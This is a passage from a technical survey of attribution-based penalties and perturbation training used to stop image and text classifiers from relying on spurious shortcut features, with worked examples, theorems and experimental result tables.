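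For L2, the proof rewrites the weights in rotated coordinates and shows that each coordinate shrinks as the penalty grows. The shrinkage affects causes as well as shortcuts, so the model can lose useful information. But each rotated coordinate is a mixture of U and S, so the weight on S alone can still rise. For example, let Y equal U, with variance 1, and let S be U plus independent noise of variance 0.25. Given enough data, ordinary training puts a weight of 1 on U and 0 on S. If we add 0.25(b_u² + b_s²) to the mean squared error, the weights become 0.57 and 0.29. The penalty has created reliance on a shortcut that ordinary training would not have used, so the L2 part of the proposition is false in general.

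The experiments by Hong and colleagues are consistent with this example. They generated outcomes from two known concepts (C₁ and C₂) and two unknown ones (U₁ and U₂), with Y = 4C₁ − 0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂. When they built the shortcut only from C₁ and C₂, every penalty worked, because the model could get the same information from the known concepts without being penalized.

They then used S = −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, and the L1 penalty moved all the weight to the shortcut. This happened because using the true causes takes weights of 1 and 2, a total of 3, while getting the same information from the standardized shortcut takes a weight of 2.3. The L2 penalty, which sums the squared weights, is smallest when about half of the information comes through the shortcut. L1, L2 and EYE also failed when the shortcut was Y plus noise.

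Causal effect regularization worked in all three cases, but the researchers had specified which feature was the shortcut by setting its effect to 0.001 and every other feature's effect to 1. This is equivalent to supplying a nearly perfect mask.

Another experiment varied the correlation between an unknown concept and the shortcut. The table gives the mean squared error after the shift.

| Correlation in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal effect |
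|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 4.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

L2 was worse than no penalty at correlations of 0.15 and above. L1 worked in every row except the last, so it is not always the riskier choice. Training error was almost exactly zero in every case, so checking it would not have revealed these failures.

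The paper's Proposition 2 gives conditions under which a penalty completely removes a shortcut S that is an exact combination of a known concept C and an unknown concept U, S = δ_c·C + δ_u·U. If both coefficients are positive, L1 succeeds when they add up to at most 1, because moving weight to the shortcut then doesn't reduce the penalty. Standardizing the features doesn't ensure this, although Hong and colleagues say it does. For example, if the two concepts are independent, coefficients of 0.6 and 0.8 give a standardized shortcut but add up to 1.4. For EYE, success also depends on how strongly each concept affects Y.

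If the three penalties in the paper's L2 formula are equal, the shortcut's weight is zero only if δ_c·β_c + δ_u·β_u = 0. For independent, standardized causes, this means that the shortcut is uncorrelated with Y. Causal effect regularization succeeds when the shortcut's estimated effect is close to zero and the penalty on it is correspondingly large. The method therefore works reliably only if we already know which feature is the shortcut.

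Results on real data were mixed. In a version of MNIST where color predicted the class in training and was reversed in testing, the right penalty strength largely solved the problem. On MultiNLI, penalties strong enough to suppress the negation shortcut also harmed predictions. The penalties also failed in a small neural network, even when the shortcut correlated only with known concepts. They acted on first-layer weights, and a network can compensate for small first-layer weights with larger weights in later layers. A penalty on input gradients prevents this because the gradient depends on all the layers. But it still needs a correct mask, and researchers have tested how much error it tolerates by deliberately corrupting masks.

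### Leaving a shortcut unmarked

Even if every feature marked as spurious really is spurious, the mask can fail by missing one. In the earlier linear example, a penalty moved weight from the spurious feature to a noisy core feature. Suppose a third feature also equals the target exactly in training, and nobody marks it as spurious. Training can reach zero error and zero penalty by giving this feature a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of 0. If the unmarked feature also flips after training, the model gets every answer wrong, just as it would without a penalty.

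Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with UrbanCars, a dataset for classifying cars as urban (such as a sedan) or country (such as a truck). Each image shows a car against a background scene, with another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, on the right. In the training images, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both are misleading in only 20 of the 8,000 training images (0.25%).

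The table compares ordinary training with Sagawa and colleagues' method, which uses shortcut labels to give more weight to groups with high loss. The last three columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both shortcuts are misleading.

| Training | Accuracy on familiar data | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
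| With background labels | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| With object labels | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| With both sets of labels | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Using labels for one shortcut reduced the harm from that shortcut but more than doubled the harm from the other. Three other methods that use labels had the same side effect to varying degrees. Li and colleagues did not test attribution penalties, but such a penalty has the same weakness if its mask covers only one shortcut, because it does not penalize reliance on the other.

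Their proposed remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, edits the training images to alter one type of shortcut at a time, trains a separate final layer on each type of edit, and combines these layers according to which kind of change it detects in a new image. With this method, the three changes in accuracy were only −2.1, −2.7 and −5.9 points. However, designers still need to know the types of shortcut before they can make the edits.

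*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains why an incomplete list of spurious features can both help and harm. In the paper's linear model, each feature either adds its strength to the total for the right answer or subtracts it. Suppose the core feature has strength 2, the background 3 and the object 1.5, and only the background is misleading. The total is then 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, and the model is right. If training removes the influence of the object alone, the total becomes 2 − 3 = −1, and the model is wrong. Its reliance on the background has not changed, but it has lost the accidental support of the object. A larger drop in accuracy therefore does not prove that a model relies more on the remaining shortcut.

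The worst case, in which both shortcuts mislead, still improves. The total rises from −2.5 to −1 when training removes the object, and to 0.5 when it removes the background instead, so removing the background alone makes every combination correct. Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy in this model never falls as the list of removed shortcuts grows, and that the list can be incomplete as long as the core feature is stronger than all the remaining shortcuts combined.

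Deep networks behaved similarly when Alavi trained them on images with edited shortcuts. On Waterbirds images with an added watermark, removing the influence of the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. In another test, with eight shortcuts, removing four reduced accuracy by an average of 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

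Mistakes about core features also do more damage when the list of spurious features is incomplete. When 5% of the background edits also swapped in a bird of the other class without changing the label, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Networks trained with edits to both shortcuts were more robust to these errors.

### When one region holds both kinds of information

Some masks must fail because the same pixels or words carry both core and spurious information. Negation words are a shortcut in MultiNLI, but "not" can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a model that ignored it would misread many examples. *MiMu* (2025), a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers, works on pixels and tokens. Its results with several shortcuts were mixed, and the paper suggests this may be because one token can carry information from more than one shortcut.

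A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that two pixels have values x₁ = c + s and x₂ = c − s, where c is core and s is spurious. A linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ computes

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)c + (w₁ − w₂)s

A mask on either pixel penalizes the use of both c and s. If the mask covers both pixels and the penalty is strong, the model loses the core information. A penalty on (w₁ − w₂)² would remove only the spurious part, but designers can write it only if they know exactly how the shortcut affects each pixel. With a single pixel x = c + s, a penalty cannot remove only the spurious part, because the output responds equally to a change in c and a change in s.

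The same problem occurs in agents. In the maze experiments, color and shape belonged to the same object, so no mask over its pixels could make an agent use one and ignore the other.

### Proxies that nobody has listed

Unlisted features matter especially for goal misgeneralization. Even if designers mark the end wall in CoinRun, an agent that keeps moving right is not penalized, like the model that used the unmarked third feature. Studying the training data more closely may not reveal the problem either because, as Alavi notes, two causal models can produce exactly the same data but differ in which feature will remain reliable. If attribution maps are accurate enough, they might show that a model uses an unlisted feature, but people would still have to judge whether the feature is spurious.

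Even a heavily studied dataset can contain a spurious feature that nobody has noticed. ImageNet had been in use for more than a decade when Li and colleagues noticed that many of its training images of cartons carried a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to all the test images, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. None of the original test images of cartons had the watermark, so the only hint had been low accuracy on that class. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the related criticism that most evaluations check whether a model avoids known shortcuts, but not whether it uses features relevant to the task.

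A partial list of spurious features still removes known failures. In Alavi's linear model, penalizing the features on a partial list never makes the worst case worse, and it can be enough on its own if the list includes the strongest shortcuts. Designers can also extend the list after each round of training. Alavi's method compares images that a model gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with those it classifies confidently, and uses language models to suggest what differs. It correctly identified the background in Waterbirds and both shortcuts in UrbanCars. But the method depends on examples that reveal the shortcut, and in the original CoinRun levels the proxy never causes a mistake that could reveal it.

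## How far attribution scores can be trusted

People use attribution scores to diagnose which features a finished network relies on. An attribution penalty instead optimizes the score, changing the network during training until the score for a spurious feature is low. A diagnostic score has to be accurate only for the network under study, whereas an optimized score has to be accurate for every network that training might reach, including networks that score low but still rely on the feature.

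Most research on the reliability of attribution scores studies their use in diagnosing trained networks. It still matters for the penalty, because a score that doesn't reflect what a network trained without it relies on is a poor target for training.

### Tests with randomized networks

An attribution should at least depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two ways. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the attribution maps before and after. The second trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

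Input gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, gave almost the same maps even when every weight was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines in an image without a trained model. A penalty on such a score would depend little on what the network had learned.

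Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After randomization, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map because the method multiplies gradients by the input. But the positive and negative scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The correlation stayed much higher when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs. This is worrying for a penalty, which squares the scores and so discards their signs.

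The results support Ross and colleagues' choice of the input gradient, but passing these tests shows only that a score depends on the weights. The score may still misjudge how much the model relies on a feature. Failing the tests is also inconclusive, because the outcome depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and gave a visibly different map for a random network.

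*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the original worry to newer methods, warning that probing and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon.

### Why an explanation can change while the output does not

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that almost invisible changes to an image can give it nearly any attribution map. Using pairs of photographs and the image classifier VGG-16, they adjusted the pixels of one photograph until its map matched the other's, while a second term in their loss kept the network's outputs nearly constant. For example, they gave a picture of a dog the map of a cat picture. They did this with 100 images for each of six attribution methods,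 including input gradients and integrated gradients. No classification changed, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

The explanation is geometric. All the images that receive the same score for a class form a surface in the space of possible images. The gradient at any point is perpendicular to this surface, just as the steepest way up a hill is at right angles to the contour line. The original and the altered image lie close together on the same surface. If the surface were flat, their gradients would point in the same direction, so a large difference in direction means that the surface bends sharply between them. Dombrowski and colleagues prove the bound

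‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀)

Here h is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ_max is the largest curvature of the surface near the two images p and p₀, and d is the distance between them along the surface. Both λ_max and d can be large in a neural network. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. If the surface is folded, two nearly identical images can be far apart along it.

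This analysis also suggests replacing each ReLU with the smooth function log(1 + e^(βx))/β when computing the explanation, which limits the curvature in proportion to β. With β around 1, the original maps reappeared. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image, worked about equally well but needed 10 to 50 times as much computation.

In these experiments, the researchers kept the weights fixed and searched for misleading images. Training with a penalty instead changes the weights while the images stay fixed, and in principle this can also produce misleading attributions. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves that a function's values on the surface where real data lie don't constrain its derivatives in directions that leave the surface. Two models can therefore agree on all real data and have very different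 gradient maps.

### What complete and linear scores leave open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the example and its output on a baseline. It is linear if its scores for a sum of models equal the sum of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over all possible orders of adding features to the input, have both properties.

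The theorem also requires the set of possible models to be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. Under these conditions, someone who sees only the scores may do no better than random guessing when inferring how the model behaves near the example. The result covers common tasks such as identifying spurious features.

Three models with a single feature x show why. Each outputs 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the example x = 1. The first model's output rises steadily. The second's reaches 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. The third's climbs to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. By completeness, x has a score of 1 in all three models. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first output, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third.

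This worst-case result proves that these methods fail on some models, but it doesn't show that they usually fail on trained networks. It also doesn't cover the input gradient, which isn't a complete attribution method. In the example, the gradients of the three models at x = 1 are 1, 0 and −2, so the gradient distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient is reliable for small enough changes to the input. For other questions, they find that repeatedly running the model on changed inputs can work better than more complex attribution methods.

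A penalty against shortcuts has to limit how much large changes in a spurious feature affect the model's output. After a distribution shift, for example, a bird might appear in front of a forest instead of a lake, which is a much larger change than making the lake slightly less blue. The gradient can miss the effect of such a change, as it does on the flat part of the second model. Integrated gradients correctly measure the effect of removing a feature, but not the effect of small changes. The better measure of reliance therefore depends on which change designers want to protect against.

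Some criticisms of attribution concern whether a feature is associated with the label, rather than whether the model relies on it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that gradients, SHAP and integrated gradients give importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the label. Suppose that x₁ = y + s and x₂ = s, where y is the label and s is independent noise. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers y exactly, and its gradient for x₂ is −1 although x₂ alone carries no information about y. This score is correct as a measure of reliance, since changing x₂ does change the output. But if designers mark x₂ as spurious because it has no association with the label, the penalty takes away the model's means of removing the noise.

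When features are correlated, two equally accurate models can rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models, and rank every pair. A penalty scores only the network currently in training, so it doesn't need a ranking that stays the same across models. The result matters more for designers who study one trained model to decide which features to penalize in the next.

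### Models known to use a planted shortcut

Researchers can check attributions against the truth by planting a shortcut themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class in each dataset. To check whether a model used this signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as spurious if its prediction switched to the signal's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

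For images with the tag, they then compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The table gives the visual similarity of the two maps, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Task | Gradient, model uses tag | Gradient, model ignores tag | Integrated gradients, model uses tag | Integrated gradients, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
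| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Arthritis from knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model used it, but often almost as much when the model ignored it. For dog breeds, the gradient map came closer to the ideal map when the model ignored the tag. A high score in a marked region is therefore weak evidence of reliance. These figures describe how the maps look, whereas a penalty acts on the size of the scores, so they don't directly show how a penalty would perform. With the blurred background, all the attribution methods revealed reliance poorly, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

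The methods did worse when the user did not know about the signal. Such a user would probably look at ordinary images, which lack it, and Adebayo and colleagues reported that the maps of spurious models on these images gave no clear warning. The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without a hint about possible shortcuts, the median rating of a spurious model was 3 among participants who saw SmoothGrad maps and 4 among those who saw no explanation. With a hint, the SmoothGrad median was still 3. Only participants who used TCAV, which scores a model's dependence on concepts the user names, rejected the spurious model, with a median of 2.

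A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may still carry information about unknown signals. This is compatible with the user study, since maps can differ in ways people can't interpret. The gradient maps of spurious and normal models did differ on ordinary X-rays, with a similarity of only 0.37 for bone age. But a user with a single model has no normal model to compare it with.

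A model sometimes makes a mistake because a feature it relies on is missing from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a model came to depend on a patch planted in training images, and it often mistook sheep for cows when the patch was absent. A Grad-CAM map of such a mistake cannot highlight the missing patch, so finding the cause requires looking at the training images.

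A penalty avoids some of these problems because designers have already named the feature and the training images contain it. But the weak results for blur apply to a penalty too, and the failures with unknown signals make it unlikely that people could complete a list of spurious features just by looking at attribution maps.

### Attribution in transformers

Most of these tests used image classifiers. Transformers add a complication because their attention layers use softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) studies layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs. It compares these input scores with the effect of deleting one word at a time. On a sentiment dataset, the correlation between the two was only 0.22, and it rose to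 0.52 when the method bypassed the softmax step. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) finds that techniques for stabilizing gradient-based attributions often don't work for attributions based on softmax attention.

Agreement between attribution methods is not evidence that they are right. Xie (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied several methods to features from sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. The methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but agreed poorly with measured causal effects. Xie also tested pairs of texts that differed by a known sentiment signal. The scores identified an inserted signal with an AUC of 0.79 but a deleted signal with an AUC of only 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.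 This asymmetry is a problem for a penalty because the penalty succeeds when a feature has no influence.

Gradient attribution may also miss the parts of a network that matter most after a distribution shift. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) trained small transformers to sort or reverse short sequences and tested them on longer ones. It concludes that gradient attribution can systematically overlook the components responsible for generalization.

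Scores that come from optimization do better. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns a ranking of a model's internal components by repeatedly replacing the values of low-ranked components with their values on a different input, and adjusting the ranking to preserve the original answer. On a benchmark for locating the components behind a behavior, this method scored 5.6 and the next-best method scored 1.95. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to this method, because it optimizes the task directly. But the method requires its own training process, which took thousands of steps in some experiments, so recomputing the scores at every step of a penalized training run would take a great deal of computation.

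Methods that need less compute are improving too. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) combines attributions across the steps of a model's generated answer. On two 8-billion-parameter models, this improved the results in all 40 comparisons on two datasets, by 11% on average. However, these comparisons measure the effect of changing parts of the prompt, and a model's response to a damaged prompt may not reflect how it treats a normal one.

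*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attribution scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of interventions and the model was trained on inputs like those the interventions produce. By this definition, gradient methods fail the first condition and perturbation methods fail the second. A model trained on partly masked text can meet the second condition for masking, which suggests that designers may need to train a model on the kind of inputs an attribution method uses before they can use its scores to penalize reliance on spurious features.

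### Lowering the score without lowering reliance

A function of one variable is enough to show how optimizing a score differs from diagnosing with it. Suppose that a marked feature x takes only the whole-number values 0 to 9 in training, much as the square in Decoy MNIST has only ten shades. Compare two models:

f(x) = x

g(x) = x − sin(2πx)/(2π)

The training inputs are whole numbers, where the sine is zero, so f and g give identical outputs on the training data. The slope of f is 1 everywhere. The slope of g is 1 − cos(2πx), which is 0 at every whole number and 2 halfway between them. A squared gradient penalty is therefore 1 per example for f and 0 for g, although changing x from 0 to 9 raises both outputs by 9. The gradient would accurately measure f's reliance on x, but a penalty on it favors g, which relies on x just as much.

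The input gradient is exactly right at every training point, because g is flat there. But it is a derivative, and the dispute is about what it implies elsewhere. Fel and colleagues prove that when the output is a linear function of the penalized features, the gradient, integrated gradients and several other scores are zero if and only if the output ignores the marked feature everywhere. A neural network has no such guarantee on its own, as later theory on gradient penalties confirms.

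Training doesn't always produce a function like g. On Decoy MNIST, Ghitu and colleagues found that the gradient penalty reduced measured sensitivity to changes in the spurious feature from 497 to 4.35, but sensitivity to core features also fell, from 332 to 7.7. On a dataset of plant photographs, sensitivity to the spurious feature rose from 4,011 to 4,520.

Fel and colleagues observed a different way around a penalty during training. They trained DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. They marked a direction in the network's internal activations rather than pixels, and found it by showing the network 64 birds, each on both land and water backgrounds, and averaging the difference in activations. They then penalized the effect of this direction on the output.

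Penalizing a fixed direction improved worst-group accuracy, but the network gradually moved its information about the background to another direction that the penalty did not cover. Recomputing the direction every 50 training steps countered this and raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%. With an update every 100 steps, the penalties tested reached 93% to 97.7%, against 51.6% for ordinary training.

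The choice of score also affected how the network lowered the penalty. When Fel and colleagues penalized the gradient alone, the network kept representing the background but largely stopped using it. When they penalized the gradient multiplied by the feature's own value, the network could also lower the score by shrinking that value, and it stopped representing the background in its final layer. Both penalties reduced reliance on the background in this experiment, but the second also removed information that another task might need.

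These successes are some evidence for the attributions behind them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes, as one way to validate an attribution method, checking whether penalizing its attributions steers a model away from a known confounder, but adds that this doesn't replace tests of faithfulness. The penalty's final value can't serve as such a test, because training has optimized it. Fel and colleagues therefore measured accuracy separately, on birds shown against both backgrounds, much as Ross and colleagues tested their network without the iris features.

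## Extending the penalty beyond the training points

As the earlier sine example showed, the basic penalty can be zero while a model still uses a marked feature, because it depends on the gradient only at the training examples. In a ReLU network, two hidden units are enough for this. Suppose that a marked feature x is 0 in one class and 1 in the other throughout training, like a watermark that is either absent or present, and consider

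f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.75)

This function is 0 up to x = 0.25, rises to 1 at x = 0.75 and stays there. Its slope is zero at both training values, even though the output depends only on x.

Researchers have tried two ways to close this gap. One is to train the network on copies of each example in which the marked features have changed but the label has not. The other is to penalize the gradient throughout a neighborhood of each example.

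### Why the basic penalty needs a smooth network

Weight decay already helps, because steep ramps need large weights. To see how much smoothness is necessary, suppose the slope can change at a rate of at most M. If the slope is zero at x = 0 and at x = 1, it is at most M/2 halfway between them, and the output changes by at most M/4. To guarantee that this change is no more than 0.1, M must be at most 0.4.

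Weight decay would impose the same limit on core features. With M = 0.4, raising the output from a flat 0 to a flat 1 along a core feature takes a distance of at least 3.2, so the network can no longer use that feature to make fine distinctions.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, derive a similar tradeoff for Gaussian processes, which start from a probability distribution over functions and update it with data. Their model has a core input x₁ and an irrelevant input x₂, and its prior assumes that outputs stay similar over a distance θ along each input. Let r be the expected value of 1/θ², so that a larger r means a rougher function. The researchers supply the training labels and also specify that the derivative with respect to x₂ is zero at every training point, as if a gradient penalty had succeeded completely. Theorem 1 then gives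 a lower bound on how much the output still changes when x₂ increases by δ:

f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂) ≥ 2δr · Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵)

The symbol Θ omits a constant that depends on the training data, so the theorem does not guarantee any particular minimum. If every label is 0, for example, the fitted function is 0 everywhere, so the constant must be 0 too. The bound also can't hold with a positive constant far from the data, where the fitted function flattens out while the bound keeps growing. The theorem is still useful because the bound contains the factor r, which zero gradients at the training points do not remove. The remaining way to make the bound small is to make the whole function smooth. A separate smoothness setting for x₂ would avoid the tradeoff, but Heo and colleagues point out that neural networks have no such setting for individual features.

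In the paper's analysis of two-layer ReLU networks, the active hidden units' contributions to the gradient cancel at a training point. When the marked feature changes, some units switch on or off, and the contributions no longer cancel. In the example above, both units are active at x = 1 and their slopes of 2 and −2 add up to zero, but the second unit switches off once x falls below 0.75. The paper proves an upper limit on the resulting change in output in terms of the sum of the squared weights. Small weights are therefore enough to keep the change small, but the proof doesn't show that they are necessary.

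The researchers also trained a three-layer network on points in a plane, with the vertical coordinate marked as irrelevant, so the boundaries between classes would ideally be vertical lines. With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundaries were vertical near the training points but curved elsewhere. Adding strong weight decay straightened them.

### Training on altered features

Heo and colleagues propose to use the mask differently. If a feature is irrelevant, changing it should not change the right answer, so the network should still classify the altered example correctly. Their loss for an example x with label y and mask m is

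ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + m ⊙ ξ), y)

Here ℓ is the classification loss, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the maximum is over all changes ξ that alter each feature by at most κ. Because the mask is zero outside the marked region, only marked features change. This loss doesn't use attribution scores, so it doesn't depend on whether they measure reliance accurately.

The size of κ matters. In the watermark example, a network trained with κ = 0.4 can still use a steeper ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, because no permitted change moves an example onto the ramp. Once κ exceeds 0.5, the altered examples of the two classes overlap, so some values of x appear with both labels and no function of x alone can fit all the altered examples.

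Theorem 2 gives an upper bound for the Gaussian process when training on altered features has worked to some extent:

|f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂)| ≤ 2C · r · δ_max · f_max

C is the farthest x₂ may have to move from any input to reach one that the model fits well. δ_max is the largest change in x₂, and f_max is the largest output. If r, δ_max and f_max all equal 1, the bound is 1 for C = 0.5 and 0.1 for C = 0.05. Designers can therefore reduce the bound by covering more altered inputs, without making the function smoother. The proof assumes that the model fits covered inputs exactly, but the definition of C allows a small error there.

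For a neural network, no practical algorithm finds the exact maximum in the loss, so Heo and colleagues compare three approximations.

The averaged version adds random noise to the marked features and averages the loss over several noisy copies. Singla and colleagues had used this method on ImageNet.

The adversarial version searches for the change to the marked features that raises the loss most. It starts from the example and repeatedly adjusts those features in the direction that raises the loss, clipping them to the permitted range after each step. Heo and colleagues used seven steps and found that more steps helped little. The search can miss the worst change because the loss may have several local peaks.

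The interval-bound version computes a limit on the loss that no permitted change to the marked features can exceed. It replaces each marked feature with an interval, such as [0.8, 1.2], and calculates the range of values each layer could produce. The loss then uses the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others.

These bounds are valid but can be very loose. For the interval [0.8, 1.2], the first term of the two-unit example lies between 1.1 and 1.9, and the second between 0.1 and 0.9. Subtracting the intervals gives an output range of 0.2 to 1.8, although the true output is 1 throughout, because the calculation ignores that both terms depend on the same x. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, and Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for networks with fewer than four layers. Looseness can also help. In this example, the loose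 bounds lead the method to penalize the ramp even though no value between 0.8 and 1.2 reaches it.

### When many pixels carry the shortcut

Proposition 1 in the same paper shows a weakness of the averaged version. Suppose D irrelevant features all equal the target y exactly, while the one core feature equals y plus noise of variance 1/K. If a linear model trains on copies in which each irrelevant feature has independent noise of variance 1, it gives the core feature a weight of K/(K + D) and each irrelevant feature a weight of 1/(K + D). The table gives the weights for K = 10.

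| Irrelevant features (D) | Core weight | Total irrelevant weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With 90 irrelevant features, the model can average out the noise. Their mean has a noise variance of 1/90, so it predicts y more precisely than the core feature, whose noise variance is 1/10. This is a realistic concern for images, where a shortcut may cover hundreds of pixels.

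Heo and colleagues take this as a reason to add the gradient penalty, but the proposition doesn't fully support that conclusion. In a linear model, independent noise of variance v adds v times the squared weight to the expected squared error, which is exactly a gradient penalty of strength v. A gradient penalty of strength 1 would therefore give the same weights as noise of variance 1. A stronger penalty would help. At v = 1,000, the core weight with 90 irrelevant features would be 0.99. Designers can raise the penalty to that level without changing the images, whereas noise that strong would obscure them. The adversarial version avoids this weakness in a linear model because the worst change moves all 90 features in the same direction, so their effects don't average out. In a deep network, the search may fail to find that change.

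The combination worked much better than either part alone on a hard version of Decoy MNIST. Half of each image contained the digit and the other half contained a simple colored decoy that revealed the label, and the two halves swapped places at random. The table gives worst-group accuracy on this dataset and two others. The plant dataset contains photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, and the background is the shortcut. ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions, and about half of the harmless lesions have a colorful patch beside them.

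| Training | Half-image decoys | Plant | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Averaged noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Adversarial + gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Interval bounds + gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

To explain the large gain on the decoys, the researchers measured the gradients of trained networks on training images. With the gradient penalty alone, the median gradient in the decoy half was 0.0023, and the median ratio of the decoy gradient to the digit gradient was 0.26. With interval bounds alone, the median gradient was 6.7 and the median ratio was 0.05. The gradient penalty had suppressed sensitivity to the digit along with the decoy, while interval bounds had kept sensitivity to the digit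 but left too much to the decoy. Combining the two methods did well on both measures.

These figures are also a reason to be cautious about using attribution to measure success. The gradient in the decoy half was almost 3,000 times smaller with the gradient penalty than with interval bounds, but worst-group accuracy was about the same.

The choice of attribution method also mattered. Penalizing integrated gradients alone gave a worst-group accuracy of only 17.6% on the decoys, and adding adversarial training raised this to 62.1%.

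Results also depended on the size of the permitted changes, as the watermark example suggests. When Heo and colleagues varied κ in the adversarial combination on the decoys, worst-group accuracy was 30.0% at κ = 0.1, 91.3% at κ = 1, 95.8% at κ = 3 and 86.3% at κ = 5. They chose settings using validation images in which the decoy no longer matched the digit. Designers without such images would have difficulty choosing κ or λ₁.

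The gains on real photographs were smaller. On ISIC, the researchers replaced the colorful patch with average skin color in pictures of harmless lesions. Accuracy on these pictures fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the adversarially trained network and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the network trained with interval bounds. Both networks therefore still appear to have used the patch. The difference between the methods is uncertain because both results after the replacement varied by about 17 points between runs.

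The plant results depend on how the test changes the background. The table's figures come from images whose background is a single average color. When the researchers instead added very strong noise to the background, worst-group accuracy was 50.8% with the adversarial combination, about what guessing would give, compared with 34.8% for the gradient penalty alone and 22.0% for ordinary training.

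Training takes longer with all of these methods. On ISIC, the gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training, interval bounds 2.2 times and adversarial training 4.9 times. Adding the gradient penalty to interval bounds raised the figure to 3.5 times, and adding it to adversarial training raised it to 7.0 times.

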